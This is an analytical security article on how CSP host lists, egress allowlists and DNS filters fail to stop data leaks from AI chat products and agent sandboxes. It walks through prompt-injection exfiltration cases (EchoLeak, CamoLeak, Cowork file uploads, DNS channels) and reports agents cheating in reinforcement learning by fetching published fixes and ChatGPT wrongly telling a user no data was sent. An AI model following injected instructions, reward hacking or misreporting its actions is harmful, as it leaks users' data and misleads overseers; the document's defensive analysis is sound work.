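Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that pages approve individual scripts instead of hosts. The server generates an unpredictable value, called a nonce, each time it sends the page. It puts the nonce in the policy and in the tag of every script the developer wrote or chose, and the browser runs only the scripts whose nonce matches. An attacker who injects a script can't guess the nonce, much as an attacker who forges a form can't guess the secret value the site expects in it. The server must never reuse a nonce, or the attacker could copy it from an earlier page.

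Approved scripts often load other scripts, which do not have the nonce. The researchers introduced the keyword `strict-dynamic`, which makes the browser accept these scripts and ignore the list of allowed script hosts.

Google tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. It began with a list of hosts in February 2015 and had to make five major changes that year. The list grew to 15 long entries and still included a JSONP service that an attacker could use. After Google switched to nonces with `strict-dynamic`, the policy needed no further changes. But this method doesn't help if an attacker can insert text inside an approved script or choose the address of a script that an approved one loads, and it doesn't stop attacks that need no script.

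Many more sites now use CSP, but most have not adopted this repair. *Security*, part of HTTP Archive's yearly web survey, found a policy on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% in 2024. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found one on 20.8% of popular sites in June 2026 (170,057 of 819,002).

HTTP Archive found `unsafe-inline` in 92% of policies' script rules, while Report URI found it in 46.8% of policies. The difference probably comes mostly from what they counted, because many policies do not restrict scripts. About half serve only or mainly other purposes, such as requiring encrypted connections or stopping other sites from framing the page. Both figures also overstate how many policies allow inline scripts, since browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when the policy has a nonce. But neither survey found nonces in more than a quarter of policies, ten years after the 2016 study.

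Some evidence suggests that the repair works for companies that adopt it. Cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payouts for reported vulnerabilities in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, according to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, which credits Google's move to CSP. The share could also have fallen because payouts for other bugs rose, and Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so these figures aren't a reliable measure of CSP's effect. The report also found, more usefully for anyone choosing defaults, that over ten years, protections that hosting companies could switch on for all their customers spread steadily, while adoption stalled for those that each site had to finish configuring.

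### How a chat reply can send data out

Chat models usually write their replies in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images, which the chat page converts for display. If a reply contains an image, the browser immediately requests it from the address given in the reply. A model that follows an injected instruction can put private data in that address, and the request then sends the data to whoever runs the server. The user doesn't have to click anything and may see only a broken image.

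Nonces can't prevent this because no script runs. The relevant part of the policy is `img-src`, the list of hosts the page may load images from. Between June 2025 and June 2026, researchers disclosed the following five leaks that got past such lists.

| Product | What the policy allowed | What an attacker could obtain | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | Microsoft hosts, including Teams and SharePoint | Emails, files and chat history | Microsoft changed its service, and customers had nothing to install |
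| GitHub Copilot Chat (CamoLeak, 2025) | GitHub's image proxy | Private source code and keys | GitHub stopped displaying images in the chat |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak, 2025) | A Salesforce-related domain with an expired registration | Customer records | Salesforce recovered the domain and limited agents' output to approved addresses |
| Superhuman (2026) | docs.google.com | Emails | Superhuman issued a fix |
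| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak, 2026) | Bing | Emails, security codes, meeting details and files | Microsoft patched the flaws |

### Hosts that pass data on

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs attacked it with a single email. The email's instructions seemed to address its human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed them. When an employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Another filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies, but it missed links written in a less common format.

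Under the policy, the browser then blocked an image from the attacker's server. But the policy's roughly thirty distinct entries covered hosts for SharePoint and Teams, both of which had a service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser could request the image from Microsoft's server, which would pass the request to the attacker with the data still in the address. The Teams route required no action from the user, while the SharePoint route worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

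SC Media reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025, and that its changes included removing such links and images from external content. They add that Microsoft reportedly offered options to keep external messages away from Copilot in some contexts, which is safer but may cause Copilot to miss useful information.

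A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another leak from the same product, this time through Bing, which was already on the list Ravia had published. Bing's image search fetches whatever image address it receives, so it could forward data just as Teams had. Microsoft's safeguard turned images in replies into plain text, but it ran only after the reply was complete, and the browser requested the image while the reply was still appearing. The attack required one click on a link to Microsoft's own site, and the demonstration stole the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code.

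Varonis recommends checking a policy's list of allowed hosts for any that fetch URLs on request. Such a check in 2025 could have identified Bing as one. The checks would have to continue, because any allowed host might add such a service later.

### Hosts that anyone can use, and hosts that change hands

Some hosts can leak data without forwarding it. Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com, which also serves Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that an injected instruction could make the assistant put the contents of emails into the address of an attacker's form. Google Forms stores data sent in an ordinary fetch request, so the attacker only had to open the form's results. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, notes that the exposed emails included financial, legal and medical ones.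 In April 2026 PromptArmor reported to OpenAI that Codex could also leak emails to a Google Form through an image, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records, had a simpler problem. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the platform's CSP still allowed an expired domain that anyone could buy for about $5. An attacker who bought it could put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent would send customer data to the attacker's domain. Roth, Barron and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in a history of CSP on 10,000 highly ranked sites, where attackers could get around seemingly secure lists through expired or mistyped domains.

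A list of allowed hosts is therefore weak even when no scripts are involved. Whoever adds a host usually has one use in mind, such as displaying icons from Bing, but the entry allows everything the host does, for anyone who can open an account there, for as long as the entry remains. Allowlists for an agent's own network traffic have the same weakness.

Five published leaks can't show how often these lists fail, because researchers rarely publish the attacks that a policy stopped. A short list is still much better than none, because it makes attacks harder. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the attacker had to find a forwarding service on a trusted host.

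### Which part of the repair carries over

JSONP and AngularJS are dangerous because of what the trusted host sends back. In a chat leak, the harm is done as soon as the request reaches the wrong server, even if the reply is a harmless picture. A host could therefore be unsafe as a source of scripts but useless for stealing data, or the reverse, so the 2016 percentages don't predict how many lists of allowed image hosts would leak data.

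Nonces solve the script problem because a page's developer knows in advance which scripts should run. CamoLeak shows why approving individual images is less effective. GitHub already had a similar system. Its policy blocked images from other companies' hosts, but its proxy, Camo, fetched outside images for pages such as project descriptions. Camo accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed, so a model could not leak stolen text by writing it into a new address.

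Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how an attacker could leak data using only image addresses that GitHub had already signed. Instructions hidden in a proposed code change supplied a set of these addresses, each standing for one character. Copilot Chat then displayed the images in an order that spelled out private text, which the attacker could read from the sequence of the browser's requests.

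If an attacker can trigger a request to any of n approved addresses and see which one was requested, each request can reveal up to log₂ n bits. With 64 addresses, that is six bits, enough for a letter, a digit or one of two symbols. Signing stops an attacker from sending a whole document in one request, but not from sending it one character at a time. Closing the channel requires hiding the requests from the attacker. A proxy could do this by downloading each image once, when it signs the address, and serving only its own copy afterwards.

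By 14 August 2025, GitHub had taken the simpler course of turning off images in Copilot Chat. Other vendors offer this as a setting. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* explains how administrators can block all images and links in the replies of agents built with Copilot Studio. Salesforce requires administrators to approve outside addresses individually. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises them to avoid wildcards that cover sites with user-written content, and to block images from any domain that does not need to supply them.

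Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching workplace documents, checks where each link came from. According to Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring*, a link can stay in a reply if, for example, a trusted tool returned it or the user supplied it. Glean treats a link as fabricated if it appears in neither the conversation nor any tool's output. This is the closest equivalent to a nonce, and it suits the problem well because the model has usually just made up any address that contains stolen data. However, Glean also keeps links on any domain the administrator has marked as trusted. If that included docs.google.com, a made-up address for an attacker's form would pass.

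Blocking outside images is the better default for a chat window connected to private data. Most replies lose little without them, and nobody has to predict what a host might do. Links are a harder case because people need them to check sources. CSP does not control which links a user can follow, so the chat product has to check each link itself or show its full address before opening it.

### AI-written apps inside a browser frame

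Some chat products run code from models or outside tools in the user's browser. Anthropic's Claude Artifacts are small web apps that the model writes and the product displays next to the conversation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI products to outside tools, and its MCP Apps extension lets a tool supply an app of this kind. Both kinds of app run in a frame with a different origin from the chat page, so the same-origin policy prevents them from reading the conversation or using the chat page's login.

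CSP then limits what the app can contact. Under the January 2026 specification of MCP Apps, a tool's developer lists the hosts the app needs. If the developer lists none, the app can run its own scripts but can't open network connections, and it can display only images that come from its own origin or are embedded in the page. Artifacts have had similar limits. They can load common code libraries from cdnjs, a public host, but can't contact arbitrary servers.

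The default policy for MCP Apps includes `unsafe-inline`, the keyword that made most policies in the 2016 study useless. It does little harm here because a chat product is meant to run unreviewed code and uses CSP to limit what that code can reach, whereas an online shop uses CSP to keep an attacker's scripts from running. For the same reason, cdnjs is a reasonable host to allow even though it offers AngularJS. The library would let an attacker run code, but the app can do that anyway, and cdnjs serves only fixed files, so an attacker can't use it to collect data.

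This default is close to what a cautious designer would choose, but it can be bypassed. The developer who writes an MCP app also writes its list of hosts, so a malicious developer can list a server that collects stolen data. The chat product should treat the list as a request and decide which hosts to allow. An app could also put data in a URL and navigate its own frame there. The app's policy does not prevent this, so the surrounding page has to restrict where the frame can go. DNS lookups can also bypass CSP.

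An app in a browser frame also has no access to the user's files or command line, which are most of what a coding agent's sandbox has to guard. The frame therefore works well for a chart, a form or a small game. It can't replace a coding agent's runtime, because the agent needs to run a project's own tools and install its packages, and CSP applies only to what a browser loads.

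## Egress allowlists and the Claude Cowork file leak

A coding agent's commands run outside the browser, so vendors limit the commands' network traffic with a proxy and an egress allowlist. The allowlist can fail in the same way as a CSP's list of hosts. In January 2026, researchers showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send a user's files to a stranger through an address on its allowlist.

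### How an egress allowlist works

A list of permitted hosts does nothing by itself, because a program can ignore it and open its own connection. The sandbox has to close every route except the one through the proxy. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down environments, used this arrangement:

1. The agent's programs send all their traffic to a proxy on the same machine.
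2. A firewall rule rejects any connection that tries to bypass the proxy, including connections from programs that the agent's programs start.
3. The proxy compares the host name of each request with a fixed list of 205 domains.
4. If the host is on the list, the proxy forwards the request. Otherwise, it returns an error.

Before each agent started, the researchers ran three kinds of probes. In the first, they attempted forbidden operations directly. In the second, they tried to get around the restrictions, for instance by using a server's numeric address instead of its name. In the third, they checked that permitted operations still worked, since a sandbox that blocked everything would pass the other tests.

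Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. An ordinary proxy can read the name of the host when a connection opens, but not the encrypted data that follows, which includes what the request asks for and whose account it uses.

Some allowlist entries are there because the product needs them. GitHub puts a firewall around its Copilot cloud agent to limit leaks of code and other sensitive information, but the firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service for the same reason.

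### The Cowork leak

Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. The user chooses a folder, and the agent runs code in a virtual machine that can access that folder but almost none of the user's other files. The allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude. Anthropic notes that Cowork can't function without it.

All of Anthropic's API customers use the same address. Each request includes a key that identifies the customer, much as a login cookie identifies a customer to a bank's website. The API can store uploaded files in whichever account the key belongs to, and a key works from any computer.

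In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved host.

Outside researchers published the flaw in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after Cowork's release. Willison (2026) wrote about it on 14 January in a post with the same title. In PromptArmor's demonstration, which used the small model Claude Haiku, the stolen file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, and Cowork never asked for approval. In another demonstration, Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better, leaked customer records by the same route. Two demonstrations are too few to estimate how often the attack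 would succeed, but the second shows that using a more resistant model did not close the route.

The flaw was older than Cowork. *Claude Pirate*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the same leak from the Claude chat app, which can also run code. Rehberger reported it on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as an out-of-scope model safety issue. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. According to PromptArmor, the flaw was still unfixed when Cowork launched.

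The original classification matters because it suggests the wrong remedy. Treating a leak as a model safety issue naturally leads to training the model to refuse more injections, but some injections will still succeed. Rehberger instead proposed a limit outside the model, where the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from elsewhere, since such a fetch can forward data, as Bing's did in SearchLeak.

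Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program that uses the API. An upload made with the attacker's key therefore looks the same as one made by the attacker. A proxy inside the virtual machine can identify where the request came from, but it runs alongside the code it has to restrain. A proxy elsewhere on the user's computer could have the same information and would be harder for that code to attack.

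The leak also shows the limits of keeping credentials out of the sandbox. Cowork kept the user's credentials in the computer's own password store, and they never entered the virtual machine. This protected the credentials but not the files, because the attacker supplied a different credential. The attack is roughly the reverse of cross-site request forgery, in which the attacker supplies the request and the victim's browser supplies the login.

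### An approved domain allows everything the host can do

By including its own API in the allowlist, Anthropic had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because an entry permits every function the agent can reach through that domain.

Someone reviewing a proposed allowlist entry should consider what a stranger with an account on that host could receive, as well as whether the company behind it is trustworthy. In the Cowork leak, the host belonged to Anthropic itself. A developer who adds a code-hosting site so that an agent can download libraries may also be letting the agent publish files there.

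*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, November 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework for testing coding agents without letting them tamper with the grading. SplitBench's proxy admits only the sites that a task needs, but the paper acknowledges that it has the same limitation. The proxy checks only the destination, so an agent can use any part of the service behind an allowed domain. The paper also compares eight testing frameworks, including SplitBench, and finds that none fully prevents agents from misusing the access it grants.

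When an agent is being tested, the main worry is what the agent can read from the network. If an allowed site hosts a published solution, the agent can read it and pass without solving the problem itself. An allowlist can't prevent this, just as it couldn't prevent the Cowork upload.

A stronger sandbox would not have helped either. Houlamy and colleagues distinguish the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy that defines what may cross it, and point out that a stronger mechanism still enforces a bad policy. Cowork's virtual machine enforced its boundary throughout the attack. The policy was at fault, so the remedy was a more precise rule.

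Such a rule can take several forms, which would have had different effects in the Cowork case.

| What the proxy checks | Effect in the Cowork case |
|---|---|
| Host | Allowed the upload |
| Host and request method | Would have blocked the upload, but also Cowork's own requests to the model |
| Host, method and path | Could have blocked file uploads, but not requests to the model made with the attacker's key |
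| Host and credential | Blocks every request made with the attacker's key |

### Read-only requests

Every web request has a method, such as GET, which asks for a page or file, or POST, which usually submits data. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex can restrict an agent to GET and two other methods that aren't meant to change anything. This setting stops ordinary uploads. It would also block the leak in OpenAI's example of a malicious bug report, because the leak uses POST.

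However, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a read-only request can still carry data out in its URL, which websites commonly log. With an allowlist, the attacker needs a listed host where they can see the data sent, such as Google Forms in the Superhuman leak.

A website can also ignore the convention that GET requests only read data. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) describes a wiki that saved edits sent by GET, so a rule against POST did not stop agents from writing to it.

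Some POST requests only read data. Git, which most developers use to manage versions of their code, normally uses POST even to download a repository over the web. A GET-only rule can therefore break a harmless download while allowing a leak through a URL. The rule is still useful for hosts that serve only fixed files, where neither problem is likely.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT fetch a page automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact URL on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so a URL it has recorded is unlikely to contain anything from them. If the crawler hasn't recorded the URL, ChatGPT has to try another site or warn the user.

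OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The second reason applies more to general browsing than to coding, which usually needs fewer sites.

Under the exact-URL rule, an agent can still leak a smaller amount of information by choosing which public addresses to visit and in what order, as CamoLeak did with signed images. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests caching responses or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. If an agent visits each of n addresses once, the order can carry at most log₂(n!) bits. For 64 addresses, that is about 296 bits, enough for an access token but not for a document. Without the limit on repeats, the total grows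 as the agent makes more requests.

The exact-URL rule would work for an agent reading public documentation, but not for most programs that call an API. The URLs they request often contain a search term or a record number, so no crawler will have visited them.

### Rules for paths

A path rule can allow one part of a host and block the rest. Zarov, Course and colleagues needed such rules when they trained groups of agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). Some agents found that the easiest way to fix a bug was to look up the published fix.

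In one set of programming tasks, the researchers removed the fix from the version history stored in the sandbox. A later audit found that agents had fetched the repository or the relevant changes from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. No attacker was involved, and nothing was wrong with GitHub. The researchers could not always cut off the network, because setting up tasks involved cloning repositories and installing packages.

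Their proxy instead follows an ordered list of rules, each allowing or denying some combination of host, path and method. It then applies general permissions for common package registries and refuses everything else. It decrypts the traffic and checks every request, including later requests on an open connection.

The policy can also change during a task. Setup runs under one policy, and the agent's own policy takes effect before the agent runs its first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the earlier policy so that the agent can't inherit permissions that should have ended with setup. Codex similarly gives its setup scripts full internet access, then turns it off by default when the agent takes over.

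The order of the rules matters, so Zarov and colleagues put the rules denying the project and its copies before the general permission for Go packages. The public service that distributes packages for the Go programming language can supply any later version of the project, including the one with the fix, and copies under other owners' names may also contain the fix.

This approach requires the rule writer to think of every route to the forbidden material. Zarov and colleagues report that closing one route often moved the cheating to another. Where the necessary paths are known, allowing only those paths is safer because a feature the host adds later remains blocked.

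Path rules are more dependable in an egress proxy than in a browser. Under CSP, browsers stop checking the path after a redirect. When a sandboxed program follows a redirect, it sends a new request through the proxy, which checks the path again. But if a host fetches the other address itself instead of redirecting the program to it, that request doesn't pass through the sandbox's proxy, so the proxy can't check its path.

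*ceLLMate*, the sandbox for browser agents, also applies rules to the contents of a request. For example, it can recognise a request that would add a new key to the user's account on GitLab, a code-hosting service. It could also allow a purchase only below a certain price. In tests, the checks increased the agent's response times by 7.25–15%. Language models chose suitable policies for a user's task with more than 94% accuracy, but some tasks still got a policy that was too strict or too loose.

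Houlamy and colleagues suggest request-level rules like these as a way to narrow the gap in SplitBench, but the proxy would have to decrypt traffic to apply them. This is a significant drawback, because anyone who took over the proxy would have access to every password and file in the requests it handles.

A model can also judge requests, so that nobody has to write rules for every site. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) routes network requests through a proxy and applies the same checks to file operations and other actions. Fixed rules decide the common cases, and a model decides the rest based on how safe the action is and whether the task needs it. Across 340 attacks of various kinds, the system reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there were no attacks, agents using the system completed 72.94% of their tasks, about the same as without it.

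That result is impressive for a system that doesn't need a separate policy for each task. But about one attack in ten still succeeded, and an attacker may be able to try again, so such a model is better used alongside a short allowlist than in place of one.

### Credentials added outside the sandbox

A proxy can also control whose account a request uses. In SplitBench, the agent's requests to its language model pass through a relay that adds the provider's key, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output. It refuses requests for file storage because one test run could use it to leave information for another. It also refuses requests for the provider's web search because that traffic would bypass the proxy.

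*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a similar system that attaches each credential only to requests for one configured origin, much as a browser sends a cookie only to the site it belongs to. To test it, the researchers looked for credentials from inside the sandbox by searching environment variables and common credential files, and by sending requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive. A vendor could run a similar test on every release.

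Someone who takes over the agent can still use the proxy. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare companies, makes this point about its own proxy, which also limits the frequency, destination and size of the agent's requests. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose giving the agent permission for particular actions instead of general use of a key. An agent might then be able to run one approved command on a server but not log in freely.

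To prevent a leak like Cowork's, the proxy must add the right credential and reject any other credential in the request. This is feasible for one familiar API but harder for an arbitrary website, which might accept a key in a header, the address or the body of the request, or accept submissions with no key at all.

Even a request from the user's own account can leak data if it posts to a public page, so the rule also has to cover the recipient. *Environment Steering* (2026) argues that an allowlist is sufficient when the user's task names the destination and the agent can send data only there. If the user asks the agent to email a report to the accountant, an injected instruction can change what the email contains, but the attacker won't receive it. The argument fails if the attacker can read the named destination, such as a public bug tracker.

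Checking the recipient does not help when a destination is both necessary and readable by strangers. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) acknowledges that its sandbox controls where data can go, but not what the data encodes. It suggests either tracking sensitive data from the moment a program reads it or making sure that no single environment has both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

Coding agents don't always need a broad allowlist entry for a code-hosting site. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent uses a local gateway instead of the remote repository. The agent can record changes and create branches as usual, and the gateway sends the work to the remote repository later. This delays publication, but most users want to review an agent's changes first.

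### When a permitted service has its own internet access

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, sandboxes with restricted network access were allowed to reach a package service, and that service became a route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is now introducing more isolated sandboxes for untrusted code and has since built more controls to separate high-risk work from the internet. It designed these controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks.

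OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack these boundaries. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their written reasoning. Some research has resumed under the new controls, while other work is waiting for further upgrades.

The requirement about supporting services is the most relevant to allowlists. If a permitted service can contact the whole internet, what the sandbox can reach depends on how well that service resists misuse, so the service needs its own allowlist. A package service, for example, could connect only to the registries it copies from, or serve packages downloaded earlier and have no internet access.

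### What a short allowlist is worth

Egress allowlists share the basic weakness that the 2016 study found in CSP's host lists, but a proxy has better remedies than a browser. A proxy that decrypts traffic can require a request to use a particular account, which a CSP entry can't do. Anthropic's fix for Cowork resembles a nonce, since the proxy checks for a value issued for that session as well as the destination. This was practical because Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the service behind the approved address. Public package registries don't issue such tokens for ordinary downloads, so the proxy has to rely on restricting methods and paths for those requests.

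Defenders of simple allowlists can reply that even an imperfect list blocks most destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on company servers, calls network policy the most direct way to stop data from leaving. Its agents can contact only a name service, a gateway and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The sandboxes that run code usually have no outside access.

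This reply is right about simple attacks. Any allowlist that left out the attacker's address would have stopped the leak of cloud credentials in Anthropic's February exercise. To defeat a short list, an attacker has to find a function at one of the listed hosts that will deliver the data. The defender can search for such functions too, and is much more likely to find them on five hosts than on 205. A flaw at a listed host is also easier to repair, because the defender can add a check at the proxy.

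An allowlist's safety depends on whether a stranger can receive data through any host on it, not on how many destinations it blocks. Cowork's list blocked almost the entire internet, but one allowed host was enough to leak the files in the user's folder. A sensible default would exclude hosts that accept uploads from arbitrary accounts, unless the proxy can restrict requests to the user's own account or to a recipient the user has named.

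## Network filters that missed a channel or misread a destination

An allowlist works only if the filter checks all traffic and correctly identifies each destination. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found sandboxes from Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic that failed one of these conditions, and one from Vercel that met both but still let data out. Two of the leaks went through DNS, the system that turns host names into numeric addresses, and browser makers had been dealing with its weaknesses since 1996.

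### How a lookup carries a message

Computers on the internet reach each other by numeric address, so a program connecting to www.example.com must first look up the address for that name. It sends a query to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider, employer or cloud company usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it finds the name server responsible for example.com and forwards the query there. The owner of example.com controls that name server and can see the full name in the query.

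The owner can also answer lookups for any name ending in example.com, including names never used before. Code in a sandbox can therefore put private data into an invented name under that domain and look it up. The resolver has no stored answer, so it forwards the name, including the data, to the domain's owner. The reply can carry information back in. The code never connects to the owner's server, and to a firewall that trusts the resolver, the traffic looks like an ordinary lookup. The resolver relays lookups much as Bing and Teams relayed image requests in the Copilot leaks.

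A host name lookup can leak only a little data, but much more than each image request in CamoLeak, which revealed about six bits. A host name can have up to 253 characters, drawn from 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen. If about 230 of those characters are free for data, one lookup can carry up to 230 × log₂ 37 bits, or roughly 1,200. That is enough for most access tokens, and a program can make thousands of lookups.

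### Names that change their address

The same-origin policy compares host names and ignores the IP addresses they resolve to, but the owner of a name can change its address at any time. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the user opens a page on the attacker's site, and the attacker then points the site's name at a device inside the user's home or office network. When the page's script makes another request to its own origin, the browser finds that the names match and sends the request to the device. The script can read the reply, even though a firewall would stop the attacker from contacting the device directly.

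Dean, Felten and Wallach described an early form of this attack in *Java Security* (1996). Netscape's browser ran applets, small Java programs that came with web pages, and was supposed to let each applet connect only to the server that had supplied it. The browser looked up the addresses for the applet's source and its destination, and allowed the connection if the two lists had any address in common. An attacker could defeat the check by listing a victim's address alongside that of the attacker's own server. Netscape then restricted each applet to the numeric address it had come from.

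Browsers adopted a similar method, called DNS pinning, in which the browser keeps using the first address it receives for a name. Jackson, Barth and colleagues found in *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2007) that pinning no longer worked. Plug-ins such as Flash and Java kept their own records of addresses, so the same name could direct the browser to one server and the plug-in to another.

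To measure the problem, the researchers spent about $30 on a Flash advertisement that tested viewers' browsers against their own servers. The advertisement appeared about 51,000 times, and the test succeeded in about 60% of cases. The researchers estimated that an attacker could temporarily use 100,000 people's internet addresses for less than $100, for example to send spam.

They proposed a program called dnswall, which stops outside names from resolving to addresses inside a private network. They also proposed letting the owner of an address declare which names may refer to it, much as CORS lets a server declare which sites may read its data. Stricter pinning would have been simpler, but it can break websites that legitimately change address, for example to move visitors away from a failed server.

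A page can leak data just by making a DNS lookup, without using the answer as rebinding does. Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld studied such leaks in *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (2016). To save time, browsers look up the host names in a page's links before the user clicks on any of them. CSP did not cover these early lookups, and the researchers could often use them to get data past a policy in popular browsers. They proposed extending CSP to cover them.

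They also found that security specialists disagreed about whether CSP was supposed to prevent data leaks at all. Some other researchers had assumed it was, and the protections they built on top of CSP were insecure as a result. Vendors of agent sandboxes have since had similar disagreements with customers about what "no network access" means.

### Offline modes that still allowed lookups

The table lists five faults in products that run code for agents. Each fault let the code send data to a destination that the user or administrator had reason to think it could not reach.

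| Product | What the setting was supposed to do | Fault | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | Allow no external access | Lookups still worked | Changed the documentation, then closed the leak in April 2026 |
| ChatGPT's code tool | Allow no direct requests to the internet | Lookups still worked | Completed a fix on 20 February 2026 |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Block all outside traffic | An empty allowlist imposed no limit | Released a fix on 26 November 2025 |
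| Claude Code's sandbox | Allow only listed hosts | The filter and the operating system read a host name differently | Released a fix on 31 March 2026, by Anthropic's account |
| Vercel Sandbox | Allow only listed hosts | An approved server made a request elsewhere | Told the researchers in October 2026 that it needed time to find a patch |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs programs for companies' AI agents. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that the product's Sandbox mode blocked ordinary network connections but still resolved public domain names. Its researchers used these DNS lookups to send commands into the runtime and get files out. They first had to get their own code running there, which an attacker could do through prompt injection or by compromising one of the more than 270 third-party packages included in the product.

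BeyondTrust reported the fault on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, rolled it back, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. The description of Sandbox mode changed from "no external access" to "limited external network access". BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the leak a month later.

AWS said publicly that the product was working as expected. Sandbox mode gave code access to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and reaching S3 requires DNS. But the code only needed to look up S3's domain names, and sandbox mode let it look up any domain. The later fix suggests that a narrower rule was possible, although the failed attempt in November suggests it was not easy to implement.

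AWS had advised customers who wanted full control to use VPC mode, in which they configure their own private network. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, argues that DNS lookups could leak from VPC mode too. This may be because the mode needs a separate DNS firewall, which BeyondTrust advises customers to set up as part of it. If so, choosing the stricter mode does not protect customers who skip this step.

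How much an attacker could steal depended on the runtime's data permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account, although a program that analyses one spreadsheet needs almost none of that access.

OpenAI's tool for running Python code in ChatGPT had a similar fault. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a demonstration with a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. ChatGPT gave its assessment as usual, while the code tool sent the patient's name and the assessment to the researchers' server.

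ChatGPT normally lets such custom versions send data to outside services only after showing the user the destination and the data. Here it showed neither, and when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point Research, the model did not recognise the transfer because it assumed the code tool could not send data out. This is a plausible inference, since the researchers could observe only the model's behaviour. An inaccurate description of a sandbox can mislead the model as well as the customer, which weakens safeguards that depend on the model's judgement.

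OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

### When the filter misreads its own rules

The two faults in Claude Code's sandbox were in the filter itself. The proxy and allowlist were in place but sometimes returned the wrong result.

An empty allowlist can mean that the user wants to allow nothing or that the user has not set any limits. Anthropic's sandbox library, sandbox-runtime, behaved as though it meant the latter. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the library did not properly enforce its network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains, so the flaw affected users who had asked for the strictest setting.

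SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix's release to 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox became generally available. The official severity score was only 1.8 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The score may be low because the fault does no harm until someone runs hostile code in the sandbox, though people use a sandbox because they expect to run code they can't trust. Anthropic's default also lets commands read files almost anywhere, so an open network exposed far more than the project folder.

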